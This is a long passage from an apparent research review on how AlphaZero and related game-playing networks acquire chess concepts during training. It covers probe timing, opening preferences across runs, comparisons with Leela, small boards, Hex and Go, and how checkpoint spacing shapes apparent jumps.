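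The influence could also run the other way, with the change in play raising the probe scores. The probes and the value regression both use positions from human games. Once AlphaZero began to open with 1. e4 and answer it with standard replies, its training games would have contained more positions like those, giving the network more practice on the kind of position used for testing. If the scores also rose at about 32,000 steps on a fixed set of positions from early self-play games, more familiar openings could not explain the whole effect.

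Research on the Hex program shows how hard it is to tell whether one concept depends on another from the order in which they appear. Lovering and colleagues expected that the program would need to represent which cells are neighbours before it could use patterns that connect them. They looked for this neighbour structure in the network's first layer by comparing the numbers learned for each pair of cells. It started to appear there only after the program had begun to do better on boards that required the patterns. Either the program didn't need the neighbour structure in that form, or the measurement missed an earlier version of it. The same could be true of mobility and chess openings.

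In Hex, the program began to pass the tests earlier in training with search than with the policy head alone. The evidence about AlphaZero's openings comes from the policy head's prior, so some changes may have appeared in games with search earlier than this evidence suggests. The delay is probably short for the first move, because the starting position comes up in every game, but it could be longer for a rare line.

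Lovering and colleagues say that their timings don't establish a causal relationship. To test for one in chess, researchers could take a checkpoint from just after the change, alter whatever the network encodes about mobility, and check whether the prior for 1. e4 falls. Retraining the network several times would give weaker evidence but wouldn't require altering it. If the opening change came earlier in some runs and later in others, and the rise in mobility's weight moved with it each time, coincidence would be unlikely, although a common cause would still be possible.

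## Does the same order appear in other runs, networks and games?

When McGrath and colleagues train AlphaZero again from a different random start, its chess concepts develop in much the same way, although the new run may settle on different openings. Researchers have also probed open-source networks with AlphaZero's design, networks for small chess boards, networks that imitate human players, and a program for the board game Hex, but these results are harder to compare. None of this work tracks king safety, mobility or space during training, so the evidence that networks learn material before king safety and mobility comes only from AlphaZero.

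### Retraining AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second run with a different seed, which changes the network's starting parameters and the course of its self-play games. They report "remarkable consistency in the development of concepts" but give no measure of it, such as the average difference in r² between the two runs. Readers can compare the two sets of plots by eye, but they could easily miss a shift of a few thousand steps.

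The value regression gives a better idea of how closely the timing agrees between runs, because its published weights are averages over three runs. Suppose the weight for king safety jumps from 0 to 0.3 at some point in each run. The table uses invented numbers to show the average weight if the jumps happen at the same point in training and if they don't.

| When the three runs jump | Average at 16k | Average at 32k | Average at 64k |
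|---|---|---|---|
| All at 32k | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One each at 16k, 32k and 64k | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If the dates differed between runs, the average would climb gradually, with a wide confidence interval in the middle of the climb. McGrath and colleagues report that the average weights for king safety, threats and mobility increase substantially only from 32,000 steps. This is closer to the first row. The runs could still differ by several thousand steps, but probably not by a factor of four.

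The basic openings also reappear. In all three runs for which McGrath and colleagues plot White's first move, the prior starts even and then narrows. Their supplement has more examples of rapid opening discovery from several seeds. Kramnik's comments, however, concern checkpoints from a single run. Nobody has checked whether a grandmaster would find the same weaknesses in another run at 16,000 and 32,000 steps.

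These reruns make it unlikely that the order of concepts resulted by chance from the starting parameters. They can't show how much the order depends on the training settings, because every run used the same network design and learning rate schedule. The second set of probes would also repeat any bias in the first, such as the penalty's effect on pawn concepts.

### Two answers to the Ruy Lopez

The runs differ most clearly in the Ruy Lopez, where White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5. Black's two main replies are 3...a6, which attacks the bishop, and the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6, which attacks White's pawn on e4. The table gives the prior for three replies in four runs, each after one million training steps.

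| Run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

In two runs AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin, and in the other two it strongly prefers 3...a6. The moves average 49% and 45% across the four runs, but no single run is so evenly split. McGrath and colleagues report many other cases in which preferences changed from run to run.

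Many players now consider the two replies equally good, though players long thought the Berlin slightly worse. Kramnik was the first to champion it at the top level. McGrath and colleagues argue that the split between runs supports the view that neither move has a definite advantage. They also point out that, if the moves are equally good, one might expect a network to divide its prior more evenly between them.

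The training loop probably explains the lopsided priors. If the value head rates one reply slightly higher, the search visits it more often than the prior alone would suggest. Training then raises the move's prior, and the next network starts its searches from that higher value. If the odds of one move over the other grew by 5% each time the program replaced the self-play network, even odds would become 16 to 1, about the ratio in run 1, after 57 replacements, or 57,000 steps. A small chance difference early in training could therefore determine which move a run adopts.

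For the same reason, the split is only weak evidence that the two moves are equally good. The feedback could also make a network settle on a slightly worse reply, if the difference was too small for the search to detect reliably. The search would be much less likely to miss a large difference. Ignoring material loses games in every run, but a network can play well with either of these replies, so it is not surprising that networks from different runs learn material in similar ways and still differ in this opening.

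### The open-source Leela networks

Outside researchers can't probe AlphaZero's checkpoints, so Hammersborg and Strümke (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*. Leela also learns from self-play, and the project publishes its networks, including copies saved during training. The look-ahead experiments described earlier used one of Leela's transformers, but Hammersborg and Strümke used an older family of networks called T30, which has 20 residual blocks, as AlphaZero does.

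The researchers probed every block of Leela's network at 12 checkpoints, spaced more closely early in training. The main text doesn't list the checkpoints. The preprint, *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), explains that they can't be matched directly to AlphaZero's because the number of games behind each one varies. The researchers could therefore compare the order in which concepts appear, but couldn't test the AlphaZero figure of 32,000 steps.

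All eight of their concepts are yes/no questions:

- whether the side to move is in check
- whether there is a mate threat
- whether the side to move has more material
- whether it can capture the enemy queen
- whether its own queen is under threat
- whether it has doubled pawns, meaning two on the same file
- whether the opponent has doubled pawns
- whether both sides have rooks on the same open file

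A ninth set of positions had random labels as a control.

Hammersborg and Strümke report that Leela's plots bear a "striking similarity" to AlphaZero's for all the concepts. Leela first learns to represent check strongly, and threats to either queen follow quickly. Pawn concepts are stronger in the earlier layers. As with AlphaZero's second run, the curves are compared by eye, with no measure of how closely they agree.

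A different group wrote the code, generated the games and ran the training, so the replication suggests that AlphaZero's results don't depend on some detail of DeepMind's software. But it covers only part of the AlphaZero timeline. The list has no king safety or mobility score, and Hammersborg and Strümke don't say where material falls in the order. McGrath and colleagues don't say when AlphaZero learned check, so Leela's most definite result can't be compared with a stated AlphaZero date.

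The probes also differ slightly. Hammersborg and Strümke describe their procedure as the same, but for yes/no concepts they tried penalties of 0.001 and 0.01, compared with 0.01 and 0.1 for AlphaZero. A lower penalty lets a probe use more of the network's activations, so a concept could appear decodable at an earlier stage in Leela than in AlphaZero even if both networks stored it the same way.

### Chess on small boards

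Hammersborg and Strümke had previously trained their own networks on 4×5 and 6×6 boards for *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*. Self-play on smaller boards takes little enough compute for a university group to run. The 4×5 program trained for 100 iterations of 250 games each, or 25,000 games, and the 6×6 program for 400 iterations of 500, or 200,000 games. AlphaZero's 2017 chess run took 44 million games.

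They tested four concepts, each with 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples. No archive of human games exists for these boards, so they took positions from games between their own checkpoints and added noise to the moves for variety. This avoids a problem in the AlphaZero study, which tested its earliest networks on unfamiliar positions from human games.

The table sets the two small boards beside Leela.

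| Concept | 4×5 board | 6×6 board | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material advantage | First | Decodable before training | No place in the order given |
| Enemy queen can be captured | At about iteration 30 | Develops during training | Soon after check |
| Mate threat | At about iteration 50 | Decodable before training | No place in the order given |
| In check | Weak throughout | Weak early, then keeps developing | First |

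On the 4×5 board, material comes first, as in AlphaZero's value regression. Threats to the queen follow after roughly 7,500 games and mate threats after roughly 12,500. But these are probe results, and material advantage is easy to compute from the pieces on the board, so its early appearance doesn't show that the program had begun to value material.

Material and mate threats can be decoded from the 6×6 network before any training, so their scores can't show when the program learned them. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this early decodability to the network's larger size and to its residual connections, which carry the input through to later layers. The 4×5 network has no residual connections, so the difference between the two boards may come from the networks rather than the chess.

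Check has no stable place in the order. It comes first in Leela, develops throughout training on the 6×6 board, and never becomes strong on the 4×5 board, even though that program learned to draw almost every game. Hammersborg and Strümke searched the whole game tree for the 4×5 board and confirmed that perfect play leads to a draw. They had expected the program to need the concept, because a check restricts which moves are legal. They suggest that the proportion of legal moves on the small board explains the weak result, but don't test this. A network may also need the concept less if the program removes illegal moves for it, as AlphaZero does.

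Their description of the mate concept also varies. In one place it means that checkmate is available, in another that the opponent could give mate in one, and in a third that the player has a guaranteed win. Recognising one's own winning move and foreseeing the opponent's are different skills, so the date of iteration 50 may not correspond to anything in the AlphaZero plots.

### Networks set to different skill levels

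Two studies compare chess networks at different skill levels, but neither follows a network through training, so they don't directly show the order in which a network learns concepts.

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies methods from the earlier work on superhuman chess networks to networks trained to imitate people of different strengths. Human concepts were decodable from these networks, and for many concepts, probes did better on networks that imitate stronger players. Simpler concepts peaked in early layers and complex ones emerged in later layers, which is an order of depth in the network rather than training time.

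These networks learned from human moves, so their concepts could have come from the players they imitate. Even a network that imitates weak players is fully trained for its task. If a probe finds little about king safety in it, the reason may be that weak players' moves seldom depend on king safety, so the network doesn't need the concept to predict them.

David Litman's 2026 paper *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* uses one network, Maia-3, for all skill levels. Maia-3 predicts human moves and takes an Elo rating as an input. Litman varied this rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 without changing the network's parameters.

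At each rating, he removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and measured how much the raw score of a chosen move changed. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

center of mass = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

Suppose only two heads matter, one in layer 2 with an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 with an effect of 0.2. The center of mass is (1.2 + 1.0)/0.8, or 2.75. If a higher rating triples the effect of the layer 5 head and leaves the other unchanged, the center moves to (1.2 + 3.0)/1.2, or 3.5.

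Litman found this kind of change for forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the center of mass in the eight-layer network moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in an early layer kept a roughly constant effect, while deeper heads contributed more as the rating rose. Blunders also shifted, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, so part of the change is unrelated to finding good moves.

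When the rating in this experiment is set to 700, the finished network predicts what a weak player would do. The same parameters can predict a strong player's move at 2500, so a low rating is not equivalent to an early stage of training. AlphaZero at 16,000 steps played badly because it had not yet learned to play better. Weak human players also know different things from networks early in training. For instance, many beginners have been told to open with 1. e4, while AlphaZero's prior gave all 20 first moves about the same probability for 25,000 steps.

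### Hex

Lovering and colleagues followed a self-taught program through training in a different game, Hex. Players take turns filling cells with identical pieces that never move and can't be captured. Hex therefore has no counterpart to material, so the study can't test whether material comes first, but it can test whether a program learns simple concepts before the more complex ones that contain them.

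The simplest of the nine concepts is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other. The crescent, trapezoid and span are larger patterns that contain bridges and offer more ways to connect. Another concept covers patterns that guarantee a connection to an edge, and two more concern ladders, which are forced sequences of moves along an edge. The last two describe cells that a player should leave empty, either because filling them can't affect the result or because one side already effectively owns them.

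For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards for the probes. They placed the pattern at different points and added random enemy pieces. In the boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's pieces at random. Each concept had a "short-term" version, in which the pattern was linked to the player's edges so that using it won the game, and a "long-term" version, in which the pattern was useful but did not win by itself.

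The behavioural tests used 100 boards for each concept. In a bridge test, both sides are close to winning and the opponent plays in one of the bridge's two cells. The program wins only if it replies in the other cell. The team made the positions this urgent because AlphaZero-style programs don't try to win quickly. From one winning position, the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games. In a less urgent test, those extra moves could have looked like ignorance of the concept.

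The program, using search, began to do better on these tests about halfway through training, before the probes improved. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search finds concepts before the network learns to encode them. By the end of training, the program could use all seven of the connecting concepts to win, but it still wasted moves in a quarter of the tests involving cells it should have left alone.

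"Discovers" may be too strong a word for what the search does. When the game is nearly over, a search can find the saving reply without recognising a bridge, by playing on to the end, where the rules determine the winner. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that all of these tests could be read as measuring whether the program stops an opponent who is about to win. The size of the delay is also uncertain, because they use a 5% rule to date the start of learning for both measures, and 5% in the rate of passing a test need not represent as much progress as 5% in a probe's accuracy.

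The study found no obvious order among the concepts. Patterns of different complexity developed in parallel, even though the larger ones contain bridges. This resembles the many chess concepts that begin to rise together at about 32,000 steps, but it does not support a general rule that simple concepts come first.

The order across the network's layers was clearer. Probes found short-term concepts best in the final layers and long-term concepts best in the middle layers. Networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern as the main eight-layer one. Lovering and colleagues see something similar in the AlphaZero plots, where check peaks in higher layers than imbalance does. They call their sorting of the chess concepts into short-term and long-term informal. The match is also loose, because Stockfish's total score, which they count as long-term, can still be decoded from the last block.

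AlphaZero's blocks also have each square's neighbours built in, whereas the Hex network receives the board as a plain list of cells and has to learn which ones touch. Some of the Hex network's training goes into learning this, so the point at which concepts emerge in Hex can't be converted into a point in AlphaZero's chess run.

### Go

In Go, a machine and people may learn in different orders. In a Go ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, so the chase zigzags across the board. It ends at the edge, where the group is captured, or at a stone of the same color that saves it. Beginners learn ladders early because the same move repeats and they can follow the line with a finger.

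To work out a ladder in Go, a program may have to account for one distant stone and a sequence dozens of moves long. Lovering and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Tian and colleagues as showing that ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, only partially mastered ladders despite its great strength. A person who played that well would have mastered them long before. This suggests that the program did not learn its skills in the human order, although it doesn't show when ladders first appeared in its play.

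Lovering and colleagues also mention a finding about joseki, the standard corner sequences that human Go players have worked out over centuries. AlphaZero played common joseki during its self-play training and later abandoned them, presumably because it found something better. In chess, its prior for 2. d4 after 1. e4 e5 similarly rose and soon fell, and the probes' fit to Stockfish's threats score improved and then declined. A program can learn a human idea and later replace it, so testing only the finished network could miss that the program had ever learned it.

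The table shows how far each result can be compared with the AlphaZero timeline.

| System | Measure | Order found | Comparability with AlphaZero's chess timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, other seeds | Probes on a second run; value regression averaged over three runs | Much the same as in the first run | Direct, but with the same training settings |
| AlphaZero in the Ruy Lopez | Prior at the end of four runs | Two runs prefer 3...Nf6 and two prefer 3...a6 | Direct, but concerns moves and not concepts |
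| Leela T30 | Probes for eight concepts at 12 checkpoints | Check, then threats to either queen | Close in design; steps don't match; no king safety or mobility |
| 4×5 chess | Probes for four concepts | Material, queen threat, mate threat; check stays weak | Limited by the tiny board and different network |
| 6×6 chess | Probes for four concepts | Material and mate threat decodable before training; check develops throughout | Limited, since two concepts have no learning date |
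| Networks imitating people | Probes across skill levels | Simpler concepts peak in earlier layers | Not a training timeline |
| Maia-3 | Removal of attention heads at different Elo settings | Deeper heads matter more at higher ratings | Not a training timeline |
| Hex | Probes and behavioural tests at 21 checkpoints | Play improves before probes; concepts develop in parallel | Similar method, but no material and a different kind of network |
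| Go | Observations of play | Joseki adopted, then dropped; ladders only partly mastered | No probes and no date for ladders |

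## Why might material come first and several other concepts follow together?

Material most likely comes first because lost pieces decide games early in training. King safety, mobility and threats may then follow together because they share computations inside the network and because better play makes all of them matter more. These explanations rest on how well they fit a timeline that was already known, and on research into other games and networks. McGrath and colleagues used the same settings in all their runs and published no experiment that varies the possible causes separately. Other causes could contribute, and the right experiment could easily rule some out.

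### Careless losses hide other advantages

AlphaZero's value head learns from the results of games. When both sides keep leaving pieces undefended, an exposed king has little effect on the result, because the side that loses fewer pieces usually wins. But an extra queen helps even a player who moves at random, because it makes an accidental checkmate more likely. Material can therefore predict results from the beginning of training, while king safety and mobility become useful only once players stop giving pieces away.

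Careless play weakens the training signal disproportionately because the training error is squared. If the side with the safer king scored +0.2 on average in careful games and the other side −0.2, a value head that learned this would lower its average squared error by 0.2², or 0.04. If blunders unrelated to the kings decided nine games in ten, the averages would shrink tenfold to ±0.02, and the reduction in error would shrink a hundredfold to 0.0004.

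In research on other board games, Neumann and Gros (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024) similarly argue that the value of an early position depends heavily on the players' skill, while the value of a position just before the end hardly does. In chess, Kramnik found that the 16k checkpoint lost pieces in bad exchanges and that the 32k checkpoint judged material well. Careless losses must have become rarer between those checkpoints, just before the large increases in the weights for king safety, threats and mobility.

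McGrath and colleagues apply the same idea to the openings. They think the network at some point understands piece value well enough for 1. e4 to bring a tangible advantage over 1. f3. They call it plausible that material should come before mobility, but they don't test this. The result for space fits poorly. Space should matter little in careless games, but its weight becomes detectable at 2,000 steps, as early as the weight for material. As explained above, this early weight may only reflect material, but nobody has checked.

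To test this directly, researchers could take AlphaZero's self-play games from training steps 4,000, 16,000 and 32,000, select positions where material is level, and measure how well Stockfish's king safety score predicts the results. If the score predicted results as well at step 4,000 as at step 32,000, careless losses could not explain the delay.

The missing prerequisite could also be inside the network. Once the early blocks accurately compute which squares the pieces attack, the scores for king safety, mobility and threats become easier to decode and easier for the value head to use. This one change could therefore make all three concepts appear together, even if the training games stayed the same. If so, probes for attacked squares should improve no later than probes for the three scores. Closely spaced checkpoints between 16k and 32k training steps could test this. However, the Hex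 program's larger patterns developed in parallel with the bridges they contain, which is a reason not to assume that the chess concepts developed in sequence.

### Material may simply give a stronger signal

Material might come first, even if the quality of play never changed, because learning it reduces the training error most. One side is often ahead in material, whatever the phase of the game, while king safety matters less once the queens are off the board.

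Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, use a simple model to study how a network learns several independent skills at once. Each skill has a level s, which starts at 0 and approaches 1, and a frequency p. The total error is

error = Σ p(1 − s)²

Under plain gradient descent, each skill improves at a rate proportional to its frequency and to what remains to be learned, so

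s = 1 − e⁻ᵏᵖᵗ

where t is training time and k is a constant. A skill with a tenth of the frequency takes ten times as long to reach any given level.

This model predicts the right order but the wrong shape for the curves. If material reached 90% of its final level at step 3,200 and king safety were a tenth as frequent, king safety would reach 90% at step 32,000, but it would already be at 21% by step 3,200 and 68% by step 16,000. It would improve fastest at the start. In AlphaZero, the weights for king safety, threats and mobility are not detectable until after 8,000 steps and increase substantially only from 32,000. In this model, a constant difference in signal strength doesn't produce such a late start.

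Real networks can behave differently. Liu and colleagues also trained a small network on two unrelated puzzles, one of them ten times as common as the other. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether a certain subset of digits contained an odd number of 1s. The network started to improve quickly on the rarer puzzle only after it had finished learning the common one, and the rarer puzzle took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long.

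One proposed explanation for why skills are learned one after another uses a simplified training method that considers only whether each parameter should go up or down. When one skill has a much larger gradient, it determines the direction for almost every parameter, and the other skill makes no progress until the first is nearly complete. The small network was trained with a related method called Adam. AlphaZero was trained with stochastic gradient descent, which adds the gradients together and, in the simplified model, doesn't delay the second skill in this way. The mechanism therefore probably doesn't apply to AlphaZero. But the experiment shows that a long wait followed by a rapid rise doesn't prove that the later skill depends on the earlier one.

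Neumann and Gros looked for an effect of frequency in programs that learn the way AlphaZero does. They trained networks on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, counted how often each position came up, and ranked the positions from most to least common. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law:

frequency of the nth most common position ∝ 1/nᵅ

with α between about 0.8 and 1. If α is 1, the tenth most common position comes up a tenth as often as the most common one.

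For Connect Four, they compared the value head's forecasts with the results of perfect play, which a solver can calculate. The forecasts were most accurate for the most common positions and less accurate for rarer ones. This is surprising because the common positions occur early in the game and are harder to evaluate, taking the solver far longer to work out.

These results support the idea that frequency guides learning, but they are hard to apply to chess concepts. Neumann and Gros mostly compare networks of different sizes instead of following one through training. They also use positions as a stand-in for the separate things a network learns, which they acknowledge is imperfect. None of their four games is chess, although they cite a 2024 study by Ruoss and colleagues in which the frequency of positions in the training data strongly affected how well a chess network solved puzzles.

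AlphaZero's openings also show that frequency alone can't determine the order in which it learns concepts. The network sees the starting position more often than any other, but it was learning that material matters while its prior over first moves was still flat.

To test whether frequency explains why material comes first, researchers could leave most positions with unequal material out of the training batches. The network would then see far fewer direct examples of a material lead winning. If it still learned material well before king safety, a difference in frequency could not be the main reason.

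### Better networks produce better lessons

Because AlphaZero learns from its own games, an improvement in the network changes what it learns next. Suppose the value head starts to rate positions with an exposed king lower. The search then visits attacking moves more often, attacks decide more of the games, and the results give the next network more information about king safety to learn from.

This feedback could lead AlphaZero to learn several concepts at about the same time. A program that attacks better also makes more threats and takes more advantage of badly placed pieces, so its results come to depend on threats and mobility as well. The timing fits, because AlphaZero's playing strength rose fastest between 16k and 32k steps. But feedback alone doesn't explain why material comes first. It would have to amplify an existing difference, which might arise because only material predicts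 the results of careless games.

Some evidence from other games suggests that what a program can usefully learn changes as it improves. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes a variant of AlphaZero that selects its starting positions for training by how much it can learn from them. In 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello, it first favoured complex middlegame positions and later moved to positions nearer the start of the game. In chess, AlphaZero similarly learned about material before openings. But the comparison is loose, because AlphaZero has no such selection rule and the study tracks phases of the game, not concepts.

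Researchers could stop AlphaZero's improvement from feeding back into its training games by freezing the self-play network at step 16,000 and continuing to train a copy on the frozen network's games. The copy would still improve somewhat, because the frozen network finds better moves with search than without it. But if the copy's knowledge of king safety, mobility and threats rose as much at 32,000 steps as it did in the original training, AlphaZero would not need better games to learn these concepts.

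A more informative experiment would train a new network on a fixed set of games between fully trained copies of AlphaZero, instead of using self-play. Those copies seldom give pieces away for nothing, so king safety would affect the game results from the first training step, and the new network's improvement could not change the data. If the network still learned king safety and mobility later than material, and still learned them together, neither careless play nor feedback could explain this. The likely causes would then be the strength of the signal and computations that the concepts share.

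### A narrower prior lets the search go deeper

In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues offer a separate explanation for Kramnik's impression that tactical skill precedes positional skill. They argue that positional play needs a deeper search because it requires foreseeing how the game will develop over many moves. A new network's prior is almost uniform, so the search divides its 800 simulations among many moves and can't look far ahead. As the network learns to give bad moves low probability, the same number of simulations can search deeper.

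A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If the search divides its simulations evenly among b moves at every turn, it reaches a depth of about

depth = log 800 / log b

With 20 moves at every turn, this gives a search depth of 2.2 plies. The depth rises to 3.4 plies with 7.3 moves, the equivalent number of first moves at the end of training, and to 6.1 with three. The real search goes deeper along promising lines because it also uses the value head's ratings, but it too looks further ahead when it considers fewer moves.

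The weakness of this explanation is that AlphaZero can learn the value of a positional advantage even when its search doesn't reach the benefit. The value head learns from the results of whole games, so it can learn that active pieces help even if the benefit comes 40 moves later. A shallow search could delay positional skill by producing worse training games and worse targets for the prior, but it doesn't prevent the value head from learning a positional concept.

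The evidence is also thin. The gaps between the tactical and positional openings were small and may be due to the larger number of draws in the positional games. In the preprint, the weight for space rises late, which fits the explanation, but mobility does not fit well. Mobility is usually a positional advantage, yet its weight rises at about the same time as the weight for threats, which are tactical.

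A test on the 32k checkpoint would take little compute because it needs no retraining. Giving the checkpoint 16,000 simulations per move instead of 800 would add at least one ply by the formula above. If lack of depth limits its positional play, the extra search should help it more in quiet openings than in sharp ones.

### How the dates depend on the training settings

Before training begins, the program fills the buffer with a million positions from random games. For the openings, McGrath and colleagues rule out the explanation that AlphaZero learns little until these games are gone and then learns the concepts together. At 4,096 positions per step, the network needs fewer than 250 steps to draw a million positions, but the openings begin to change only at about step 25,000. By then the program has refreshed the self-play network 25 times.

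The random phase probably lasts a little longer than their figure suggests, because the untrained network keeps producing games until the first refresh at step 1,000. AlphaZero averaged about 63 games per training step in the 2017 run. If each game supplied 30 positions, the buffer would turn over in about 530 steps, and the last random games would leave it around step 1,500. That is still far too early to explain a change at step 25,000 or 32,000.

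McGrath and colleagues say the onset would shift if the program refreshed the self-play network more or less often. They don't report testing this, but doing so would also test the feedback explanation. If AlphaZero needs about 25 rounds of improvement before it adopts standard openings, a refresh every 500 steps would move the onset to about 12,500 steps, and a refresh every 2,000 steps would move it to about 50,000. If it mainly needs a certain number of parameter updates, the onset would stay near 25,000.

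The researchers chose their settings by searching for the configuration that gave the strongest program, and they did not examine settings that made it much weaker. Other designs can learn at a very different pace. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a 2019 paper on the program KataGo, reports that it learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, based on an estimate of how many network evaluations each used in self-play. The comparison measures playing strength in Go, not concepts in chess, but it leaves little reason to expect the figure of 32,000 steps to apply generally.

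The first cut in the learning rate, at step 100,000, came too late to explain the rise at 32,000, but it may partly explain the plateau at about 128,000. Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate gives a rough measure of how far training can move the parameters in each interval.

| Interval | Calculation | Steps × learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32k to 64k | 32,000 × 0.2 | 6,400 |
| 64k to 128k | 36,000 × 0.2 + 28,000 × 0.02 | 7,760 |
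| 128k to 256k | 128,000 × 0.02 | 2,560 |

The interval from 128k to 256k has four times as many steps as the one from 32k to 64k, but only 40% of the total movement by this measure. A chart that gives each doubling of the step count the same width could therefore show a plateau after 128k even if the network still had much to learn.

A cut in the learning rate can also have the opposite effect. *Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (2020) describes a Go network that had stopped improving at a larger learning rate and made further progress only with a smaller one. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because large updates keep disturbing skills the network has already learned. The cut at 100,000 steps might have helped AlphaZero's probe scores reach their plateau, or it might have stopped them from rising further. Training another run with the first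 cut at 200,000 steps would help show which explanation is right. If the scores still levelled off at about 128,000 steps, the learning-rate schedule would not be the cause.

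## Was the learning stepwise or abrupt?

AlphaZero's learning was stepwise in that material came to matter before king safety, threats and mobility. It was also fast, with much of the measured change happening in the first 6% of the training run. The published measurements are too far apart in time to easily tell whether any single concept arrived in a jump. The measurements of opening moves, which are the most closely spaced, suggest that learning started late and then progressed quickly but continuously.

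### Order, clustering and jumps

Learning is stepwise if the network learns concepts one after another in a definite order. It is abrupt if most of the learning of a concept happens in a small part of training. But people also use "abrupt" to mean that the network learns many concepts within a short span, which is clustering rather than a jump in any one concept. Neither implies the other. The network could learn twenty concepts slowly and together between 16,000 and 64,000 steps, which would be clustering without jumps. It could also learn each concept in a jump, with the jumps scattered over the whole run.

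To establish an order, researchers have to date every concept by the same rule and find the same sequence in several runs. The value regression comes close to meeting this standard for material. To establish clustering, they need dates for all the concepts, including the late ones, to compare the spread of dates with the length of the run. McGrath and colleagues say that many concepts begin to rise at about 32,000 steps, but they don't say how widely the dates vary. Jumps are the hardest to establish, because the checkpoints have to be closer together than the rise itself and the measure must not make a steady change look sudden.

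*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, adds that a network's behaviour and its internal representations can change at different times, and one can change more abruptly than the other. A sudden change in AlphaZero's openings would therefore not prove that the concepts behind it had appeared suddenly.

### How far apart the checkpoints are

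The program saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the team could choose from about a thousand. The text of the preprint doesn't list the ones they probed, but the steps it mentions double from 16k to 128k, and the 2k and 8k in the journal article fit the same series. If the team doubled the step count throughout, they probed only ten checkpoints from 1k to 512k.

McGrath and colleagues chart first moves on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of training steps takes up the same width. The interval from 32k to 64k is therefore as wide as the one from 500k to one million, although the first covers 3.2% of the run and the second covers half. A rise spread over the second half of training would look as steep as an equal rise between 32k and 64k, despite being about 16 times slower. A linear axis instead squeezes everything up to 64k into the first 6.4% of the chart, where almost any change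 looks abrupt.

Both axes are valid, but they show the length of a rise relative to different things. A rise between 16k and 32k steps is short relative to the whole run, taking up 1.6% of it, but it lasts as long as all the training before it.

Wide spacing can also create a jump or hide one. Consider an invented concept whose probe score follows a smooth curve,

score = 0.8 / (1 + e^(−(t − 24)/2))

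where t is the training step in thousands. This score takes about 9,000 steps to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level. A second invented concept stays at zero until step 22,000 and then reaches 0.8 within a few hundred steps.

| Training steps | Smooth climb | Jump | In the doubling series? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 16k | 0.01 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 20k | 0.10 | 0.00 | No |
| 24k | 0.40 | 0.80 | No |
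| 28k | 0.70 | 0.80 | No |
| 32k | 0.79 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 64k | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |

Someone who probed only the doubling series could not tell these two concepts apart. Both would seem to jump on a chart that showed each checkpoint as a separate column, and to climb steadily for 16,000 steps on a chart that joined the points with a line.

The reported curves have the same ambiguity, since a sharp rise in king safety, mobility and threats at about 32k fits either column of the table. Stockfish's total score is a little more informative because it rises from 16k to 128k. A single jump would have brought it to its final level within one interval, so at least part of the rise was gradual. The team could resolve this for the other concepts by probing the 25 saved checkpoints from 16k to 40k.

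### The opening moves in finer detail

McGrath and colleagues date the changes in opening play more precisely than the learning of concepts. The network's prior over first moves stays roughly even until about 25,000 steps, then shifts to 1. e4 over some 10,000 steps. The program replaced the self-play network ten times in that period, so the shift was not a single event. The way the policy head computes probabilities might also make a steady change look sudden. It gives each move a raw score, raises e to the power of that score, and divides the result by the total for all moves.

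Black's replies to 1. e4 provide a test. The four standard replies start with 20% of the prior and reach 80% by 60,000 steps. Suppose their raw scores rise together by an amount x while the other 16 moves stay where they were. The share of the four is then

share = 4eˣ / (4eˣ + 16)

The share reaches 80% when eˣ is 16, so x is ln 16, or about 2.77. The table shows the share as x rises in equal steps.

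| Rise in raw score, x | Share of the four replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.69 | 33% |
| 1.39 | 50% |
| 2.08 | 67% |
| 2.77 | 80% |

The share climbs almost as steadily as the score and is at 50% halfway, so the conversion from score to share doesn't create a jump in this case. It can't hide a long build-up either. If the scores had risen steadily from the first training step to step 60,000, the four replies would already have had 44% of the prior at step 25,000, but the network's actual prior was still roughly even then. Something changed at about that point, and the change took about 35,000 steps to complete.

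The conversion from scores to probabilities matters more for a single move. To go from 5% to 50%, a move's score must rise by 2.94 relative to the other 19 moves, and after half that rise its probability is still only 19%. Part of the apparent surge of 1. e4 may therefore come from the conversion.

### The comparison with language models

McGrath and colleagues compare AlphaZero's rapid learning of openings to shifts in large language models that resemble a "phase transition". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied one such shift in 34 transformers.

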